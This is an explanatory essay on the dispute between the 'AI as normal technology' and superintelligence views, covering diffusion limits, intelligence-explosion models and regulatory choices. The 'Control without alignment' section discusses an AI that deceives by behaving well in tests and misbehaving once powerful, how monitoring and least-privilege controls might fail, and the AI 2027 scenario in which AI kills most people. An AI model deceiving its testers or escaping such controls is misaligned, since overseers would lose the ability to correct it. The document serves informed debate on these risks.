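# Is AI a normal technology? The dispute over how fast it will change society and how to regulate it

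## The two views and the regulatory choice between them

Governments are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) while experts disagree about what kind of technology it is. One view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Its proponents expect the effects of AI to arrive over decades, as firms, professions and laws change, and think governments can manage them with ordinary policy tools. The other view is that AI may soon reach superintelligence, far exceeding the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and will then change society faster than institutions can adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold the first view, call it the normal-technology view and the second the superintelligence view. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026)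 argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are fundamentally about whether AI is normal.

### Two texts from April 2025

The dispute took its present shape in April 2025, when two texts appeared twelve days apart. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on April 3 and predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It illustrates this forecast with a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI systems above all to do AI research. Better systems speed up the research, which yields better systems, and over the course of 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing all humans at all tasks. The story has one ending in which the developers race on and AI eventually kills most people,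 and a more hopeful one in which they slow down.

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, because he thought it was taking unacceptable risks. He now directs the AI Futures Project, the research group that produced the scenario. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. The date in the title misled some readers. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the *AI 2027* web page to explain that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

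On April 15 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published "AI as Normal Technology", a long essay by Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They describe AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, because it does good or harm only once someone uses it, and that happens slowly enough to leave many chances to intervene. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think society should be concerned with power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people who use AI gain that power too.

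The word "normal" has caused much confusion. Electricity and the internet both count as normal in the essay, so the word cannot mean minor. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal, which seems fair in ordinary English. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

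"Normal" does not mean predictable either. The guide cites AI companions, and the delusions that some people have developed in long conversations with chatbots, as effects that surprised most observers. It also cites the manipulation of elections by AI, which was widely predicted but had not happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. The most common mistake has been to read their essay as a forecast that AI will stop improving. Interest in it surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they had probably misunderstood it. A new model's performance is not evidence for or against their view, which makes the view hard to refute with test results. They have acknowledged, however, that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement,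 a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

### From a language model to a changed law firm

Much of the disagreement concerns the steps between a laboratory result and a change in how people live or work. Narayanan and Kapoor name these steps, and the law professor Paul Ohm used legal research as an example of them in his June 2026 review of their work for Jotwell.

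Suppose a company trains a new large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. This is *invention*, the development of new methods. The model's *capability* is what it can do in tests, such as finding the precedents that bear on a case, whether or not lawyers use it for that. A software firm then builds the model into a legal research tool with a database of judgments and a citation checker. This is *innovation*, the making of products. The firm *deploys* the capability when it makes it available to users by putting the tool on sale. A law firm *adopts* the tool when it decides to use it. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which use spreads and deepens, as other firms follow, partners change how they bill clients and train junior lawyers, and courts write rules about what lawyers may delegate to AI.

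In his 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divided diffusion further, separating early adoption from adaptation, the reorganisation of work around the new technology. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has not really started, even in software engineering, where AI tools were adopted early.

The difference matters when interpreting adoption figures. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. That is extraordinarily fast adoption. But the figure doesn't measure how much of a lawyer's work the tools do or whether any firm runs differently because of them, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their view.

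### Three speeds

Alexander complains, with some justice, that the public knows the two teams as the people who think AI will be slow and the people who think it will be fast. "Slow" and "fast" could refer to any of three rates, which could be very different: how fast capabilities grow, how fast people put them to use, and how fast harm can arrive.

The two teams' views on the growth of AI capabilities are closer than their reputations suggest, at least for the next few years. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions that the two sides strongly disagreed about, and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor, which Carlini first drafted. All of them thought it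 possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on every benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) that leading developers were then using to report capabilities. They also thought it possible that at the end of 2029 AI would still fail to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.

Everyone who signed the statement accepts that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, defined as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, each somewhat later than when they published their scenario.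 Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build such a system in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, at the real world's pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two teams therefore agree about test scores for some years ahead, but disagree about how much can be inferred from those scores about the automation of actual work, including AI research.

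The two sides disagree much more about the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say this depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, which they expect to stay slow even when a product is free and instantly available. Alexander answers that the most aggressive users will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most cautious ones. The adopters who matter in the scenario are AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own models.

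To some extent, the two teams are looking at different users of AI. "AI as Normal Technology" draws many of its examples from hospitals, courts and factories, and explicitly excludes military AI. Evidence that the average firm changes slowly would therefore count heavily against predictions of sudden economic upheaval, but much less against *AI 2027*, whose scenario requires only a few fast adopters.

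Harm may follow a different timetable from either. A law firm might need years to reorganise around a language model, but a fraudster needs only access to the same model to write emails that trick people out of their passwords. The amount of damage depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often favours defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them. *AI 2027* is most concerned with a danger that could build up inside an AI company, in a system that no customer has ever used. Both teams share some of this concern, agreeing in the Asterisk statement that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they took place in secret.

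Regulation tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which scholars call the pacing problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this problem is real and would remain even if the spread of AI never sped up. Slow diffusion gives legislators time to address a harm only if that harm depends on diffusion.

### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The leading AI systems now work largely as agents, programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. They have improved very quickly at work whose results are easy to check. The evaluation organisation METR recently estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps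 80% of the acceleration. That estimate was the main reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. As recently as February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. On November 10, the day the new forecast came out, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between easily checked tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected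 the research papers that leading agents produced in their tests.

Some prominent writers fit neither camp. Thompson thinks AI has so far looked normal in its economic effects but abnormal in its risks, and he favours extraordinary government measures. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which are vast impersonal systems that process information and reshape relations among people without having purposes of their own. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), sympathises with the normal-technology argument but thinks "normal" is the wrong word for machines that their makers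 struggle to understand and constrain.

Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that mixing the two worldviews risks self-contradiction, but Thompson's mixture is coherent by their own account. They write in their guide that the economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader may accept one without the other.

A government that takes the normal-technology view will mainly prepare society to absorb and limit harm, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. One that takes the superintelligence view will try to restrict or slow the technology itself, either by pausing development or through nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run and modify.

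## The argument that society sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a better AI model to a changed economy into four stages: methods, applications, early adoption, and adaptation. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that a better model cannot remove most of these limits because they lie outside the laboratory. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage with an example from software and a way to measure it. The speed limits in the third column come from the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

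| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, researchers' attachment to established ideas | Benchmarks |
| Applications | AI code editors | Safety testing, unreliability, tacit knowledge, the cost of real-world experiments | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with a tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits | Surveys |
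| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Changes to organisations, professions and law | Economic indicators |

The later stages also feed back into one another. When people use a product, developers learn what to fix, and once they fix it, people rely on the product more. With electricity, computers and the internet, this loop took several decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods, the first stage, improved arbitrarily fast. They also think AI research has limits of its own, and cite a finding by Johan Chu and James Evans that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

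### Making a product that people can trust

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about safety comes from predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. In earlier work they listed about 50 such uses, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. Few used more complex methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that where decisions have grave consequences, diffusion lags decades behind innovation, largely because nobody can test a complex model on every situation that will arise.

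Their example of what goes wrong is a tool from Epic, an American maker of medical records software, that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In testing, the model could therefore "predict" diagnoses that doctors had already made, but hospitals need the warning before a doctor prescribes the antibiotics.

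The sepsis tool was already in use when these failures came to light, so the case is better evidence that hospitals should be cautious than that they are cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation to enforce caution, citing the American Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. But regulators sometimes act only after the damage is done. For example, they introduced new curbs on automated trading, such as circuit breakers that halt the market, after the Flash Crash of 2010.

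In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander dismisses both examples as outdated. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types a question. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says colleagues often ask a language model to check a treatment plan for problems.

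Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical figures differently in their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the tasks included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% suggests that the two surveys asked about different things. Alexander is right that individual professionals can start using AI in a hospital before the hospital adopts it. But those doctors still make the decisions and are liable for them, so their use of AI is weak evidence of how soon hospitals will let software decide alone.

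The essay's other main comparison is between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed little more than a description of the game, computing power and a few hours to surpass every human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. That loop has taken over two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

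Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem a capability-reliability gap. A system can perform a task impressively and still fail too often, or too unpredictably, for anyone to depend on it. Even in booking travel, mistakes are costly enough to make it hard for an AI agent to learn on the job.

Narayanan's team has since measured the gap. In the July 2026 keynote, published on AI as Normal Technology, he explained that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the second one did. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two. The team therefore measured how consistent agents were, how well they worked after small changes in their surroundings, whether they detected their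 own failures, and whether people could undo the damage. In models from three leading companies spanning about 24 months, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than the sepsis tool because it measures the claimed limit directly and in recent systems. However, unreliability is a limit of the technology, not of society. If developers made agents reliable, this limit would disappear even if no hospital or legislature changed. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving.

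### Whether learning has a speed limit

Alexander's best objection is that teenagers learn to drive within months, practising only now and then, and some drive tolerably well after 10 to 20 hours. If a person can do that, the decades spent on self-driving cars reflect poor data efficiency, meaning the software learns too little from each example. Alexander sees no reason why AI should stay less data-efficient than people, or stop at the human level, so he treats data efficiency as a variable in a forecast, one that developers can improve.

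One reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles disputed the comparison in a comment on the post. To turn a motorcycle, riders must briefly steer the wrong way, and learners do this without being taught or noticing. They may be relying on evolved abilities for balance and movement, which software would have to acquire from scratch. If so, the teenager is a less impressive example of learning from little data. But the speed limit still may not hold, because developers might find a way to give software those abilities too.

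The objection also applies to some of the essay's limits more than others, and it is strong against the claim about tacit knowledge, the know-how that organisations never write down. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to acquire this knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, partly because firms and individuals will not want to share sensitive data with AI companies. This would be a much smaller obstacle for an AI that learned from a few weeks in an office, as a good new employee does.

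Data efficiency helps less when someone has to prove that a system is safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so a regulator needs a long driving record to tell whether a self-driving car kills fewer people than human drivers do, however quickly the car learned to drive. Narayanan notes in the keynote that trials of a new medical treatment often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Better AI might pick more promising drugs to test, but patients would still take time to recover or fall ill. The essay extends the point to economic policy and other social questions, where learning something new may require experiments on people or organisations. It argues that societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

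### Changing the organisation

Even once a product is reliable, people have to work out how to use it in their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individuals to change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions are less predictable, because reform often requires many parties to act together. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious.

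They also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already made many routine steps fast, and regulation or other outside constraints often cause the delays that remain. In the keynote, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging had been only about a third of software engineers' work. AI has done little to shorten the rest, which includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, and he expects companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers to gain little too.

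Narayanan and Kapoor also have an economic reason to doubt that a large part of the economy will be automated all at once. When a machine takes over a task, the price of that task tends to fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. An AI that could do every valuable task of 2026 might therefore be unable to do every valuable task of 2040. This reasoning fails if AI can switch tasks as easily as people can. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the joint statement in Asterisk, where both teams agree that strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks.

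Alexander's answer to the rest is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection: that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair but limited. A technology could take 40 years to spread and still have effects that electricity never had. The four stages support a forecast about timing, but the claim that people will stay in control needs a separate argument.

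Some of the speed limits may not last, because Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves trying to raise them. When they announced a new research organisation in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that finding a bottleneck should be only the start of the analysis. If clinical trials are holding up new medicines, for instance, the next question is whether computer simulation or regulatory reform could speed up drug testing. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are already safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, AI will change society sooner than earlier delays suggest.

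### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is about safety and does not depend on slow diffusion. Thompson accepts their account of the labour market but does not share their confidence about risk. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why someone can hold both views. Their forecast about jobs depends on how fast organisations change, but an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

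Both arguments assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, a premise the September 2025 guide mentions in passing. Anyone who rejects that premise has reason to doubt both arguments. Alexander expects AI companies that have superintelligence to use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If he is right, neither slow institutions nor ordinary safeguards would offer much protection.

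Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument for the premise by objecting that nobody has defined "intelligence" well enough to compare species, let alone rank them on a single scale. In their view, power is what matters for society. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, so by those ancestors' standards they are already superintelligent.

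Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They concede that AI alone does as well as a person using AI at chess, where speed matters so much that the person can do little better than defer to the machine. But they think few important tasks resemble chess. When a task does require superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. In other tasks, including forecasting elections, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

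Alexander replies with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody claims that size has no single scale, since a snake might be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and that a person standing on top of a train is, in a sense, larger than the train. Yet everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way, in that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

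The parody defeats the claim that superintelligence is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. It is less effective against the comparison between AI alone and people with AI. A person adds almost nothing to the size of a train, but may add a great deal to an AI system's work, or nothing at all, depending on the task. So the disagreement is an empirical one about how many important tasks will turn out like chess, where a person adds nothing.

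In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander had mostly talked past them, though they did not respond to the parody. For example, Alexander had argued that there was no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have brought human abilities to their highest possible level. They answered that they had never thought biology set the level. They said human ability depends on tools, including AI, so better AI improves the abilities of people using it as well as those of AI acting alone. That clears up a misunderstanding, but it leaves open whether AI acting alone might improve faster than people using AI.

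In the keynote, Narayanan described the same comparison as a race, which he thinks people can win if they do not let AI act alone in ways that threaten human control. The essay made a stronger claim, that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people using it. Because the newer claim allows that people could lose, it is easier to believe but less reassuring.

### Control without alignment

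Aligning an AI system means making it act as its developers and users intend. Proponents of the superintelligence view think alignment is essential because they doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but propose instead to stop capable systems from acquiring power.

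Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods from existing engineering. *Auditing* means assessing a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards. *Monitoring* means watching it as it runs, so a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. *Fail-safes* return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. *Least privilege*, a principle from computer security, means giving a system access only to what its task requires. A travel agent program might get a calendar and a payment card with a low limit, but no access to the company's payroll. Engineers can also make actions reversible, or use simple, dependable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They think the person would soon approve actions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win.

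They expect companies to use these methods mainly because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently, because researchers still struggle to trace its harms to particular products. A company that gradually gave its AI too much access might also escape punishment, at least until something went badly wrong.

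Deception is a harder case, because an AI system might behave well during testing and misbehave once it has gained enough power. The essay treats this as an important engineering problem, and relies partly on organisations trusting systems with more consequential work only after they have proved reliable. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible would never be given such work, but a deceptive system might pass every early test. The essay's defences against deception are that developers can examine a system's internal workings, that AI can help detect deception as well as commit it, and that protections such as secure infrastructure would still work if a deceptive system got through.

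Alexander doubts that these would be enough. He cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from anyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and that nothing will protect you from Mossad. Alexander adds that intelligence agencies do not rely on computer security alone. The CIA also has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies, which is the human equivalent of alignment. He thinks control is useful for gaining time while AI is close to the human level, but expects it to fail against anything much more capable.

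The comparison assumes an adversary that already has the resources of a state, which Narayanan and Kapoor propose to withhold. Intelligence agencies also support their side more than Alexander allows. The agencies vet their staff, but vetting sometimes fails, so they also apply the principle of least privilege, limiting each officer to the secrets the job requires. The comparison supports using both alignment and control, and gives little reason to think that either would suffice against a superhuman opponent.

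The September 2025 guide's answer is more confident than detailed. It asserts that control without alignment is possible, doesn't seem particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough, because many limits on an AI system's power are external to it and the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The joint statement in Asterisk is more cautious. The signatories all agreed that alignment is unsolved, that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagreed about strong AGI. The signatories from AI 2027 expect forms of control other than alignment to fail against it.

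Control also depends on people refusing to hand over power even when handing it over would be convenient or profitable. In the keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that preventing it would take difficult political work. Alexander gives a discouraging example from July 2025, when the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, apparently without testing the change, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The episode was far from a catastrophe, but Grok's quick return is some evidence against the view that bad behaviour keeps a system from gaining people's trust.

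### What could prove it wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, and they do not count a new model's performance as evidence for or against it. If the thesis is only that AI affects society through its use, and that people therefore have many chances to intervene, hardly anything could refute it. But they also claim that adaptation will take decades, that people using AI will keep up with AI acting alone, and that control will work without alignment, and any of these claims could be false even if the narrower thesis is true.

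Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would prove them wrong. In the Asterisk statement, they accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan said in the keynote that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. The original essay offers a test that could come sooner. They had seen no rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they called the adoption rate a key metric to track. If a large, safety-critical industry reorganised itself around AI within a few years, that would be strong evidence against their view.

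The condition about strong AGI is less demanding than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor define AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they might not count a system as AGI if it did all of an AI company's research but had never worked anywhere else. *AI 2027* warns about this situation. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. If governments gave AI control of critical systems and disaster followed, their forecast that people would stay in control would have failed, but they could fairly reply that nobody had taken their advice.

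They are right that a better model is little evidence of how fast courts or hospitals will reorganise. But test results could weaken their other claims more than they suggest. If agents became dependable in a single generation of models, one of the speed limits would disappear, and if AI did most professional work better without human help, the argument about power would be weaker. The guide comes close to conceding this. It describes plans for an early warning system to detect when agents can transform particular fields, and says that reaching those thresholds would put much more strain on the theses about non-technological barriers.

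## The argument that AI will outrun institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. People who hold the superintelligence view think such improvement would overwhelm the limits the forecast relies on. They expect AI to take over AI research, which would speed up progress. The resulting systems would help remove the obstacles to their own use. Companies and governments would adopt them quickly for fear that a rival would do so first, while legislatures, courts and regulators would still work at human speed.

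A forecast of sudden economic upheaval depends on all of these claims, but a safety warning depends on fewer, because a company could lose control of a system that no customer had used.

### Automating AI research

*AI 2027* gives the argument a timeline in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has impressive but unreliable agents in 2025, automates much of its coding in 2026 and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely.

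*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, presents a version of the argument without a story. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. AI already writes most of the code at these companies.

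Full automation would create a very large workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. If an AI system could match an expert using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even their low figure of 2 million is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. It is much harder to estimate how fast such a workforce would make discoveries, because many of the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work and all of them would need chips to test their ideas.

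### The arithmetic of self-improvement

The simplest model of the loop has one parameter, r, the returns to research effort. Let K be the total research effort so far, and let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose A = K^r. Once AI does all the research, the effort it adds each month is proportional to A.

Each time A doubles, the workforce doubles too, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r = 2, twice as many researchers have to do 1.41 times as much research, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, they have to do four times as much, so it takes twice as long. Doublings get faster only when r exceeds 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

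| r | First four doublings, in months | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | Limit at about 55 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | Limit at about 20 months |

The limits arise because, when r is above 1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With r = 2, the doubling times add up to 6/(1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so the model must fail before then. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible first.

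The best published evidence they found on r comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for explosive progress. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to project how quickly AI progress might accelerate after full automation. Their model uses 1.40, on average, for how much a larger workforce speeds up progress and 1.01 for how much harder improvements become to find. The ratio of these numbers is r, while the difference, 0.39, determines how much the doubling time shrinks, with each doubling taking about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about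 a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

The figure of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the workforce would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's efforts. If doubling the workforce only doubled the rate of progress, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration after about two years, which is later but still soon.

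A more serious problem is that computing power was also growing rapidly during the period the estimates cover. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips grew more slowly. They also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the estimate in either direction. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher. These economic models have been tested on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they apply to anything much faster.

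### Chips, data and waiting

The simple model assumes that more researchers can always make more progress with the same chips, but testing an idea usually requires an experiment, which uses computing power. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they would reduce the computing power each experiment needs but make training runs more powerful by the same proportion.

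It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions, but a small experiment may reveal little about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want AI companies to report how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. This uncertainty seems to be the biggest gap in the argument, because a high r would not help if the 20 million researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips.

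Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, which is longer than the fourth doubling in the table when r = 2. Developers can partly avoid the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. An August 2026 update to AI 2027's forecasting model added training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

A shortage of data could make the acceleration uneven. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce superhuman programmers well before superhuman biologists. Chan and colleagues say this would give society more time to respond. They also think the gains from automation are not yet large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips,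 though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Fast adopters and their rivals

If the loop does run, AI companies matter most among the aggressive adopters that Alexander expects to set the pace. Their use of AI drives the loop, and they can use a new model before anyone outside has seen it.

His evidence about the other two groups, governments and the military, comes from the AI Futures Project's reply and is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in mid-2025, more than a year before the military begins working with OpenBrain in the scenario. But an army could buy AI in 2025 and still take a decade to reorganise around it.

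Alexander's strangest example is a better one, because it shows how average use can be a poor guide to influence when a few users have a great deal of power. On the day *AI 2027* came out, several news organisations reported that the Trump administration's new tariffs matched a formula that four popular AI models recommended when asked. The government denied using AI, and nobody has shown that it did. But if a staffer had taken the formula from a chatbot, a single conversation would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the statistics on hours of AI use.

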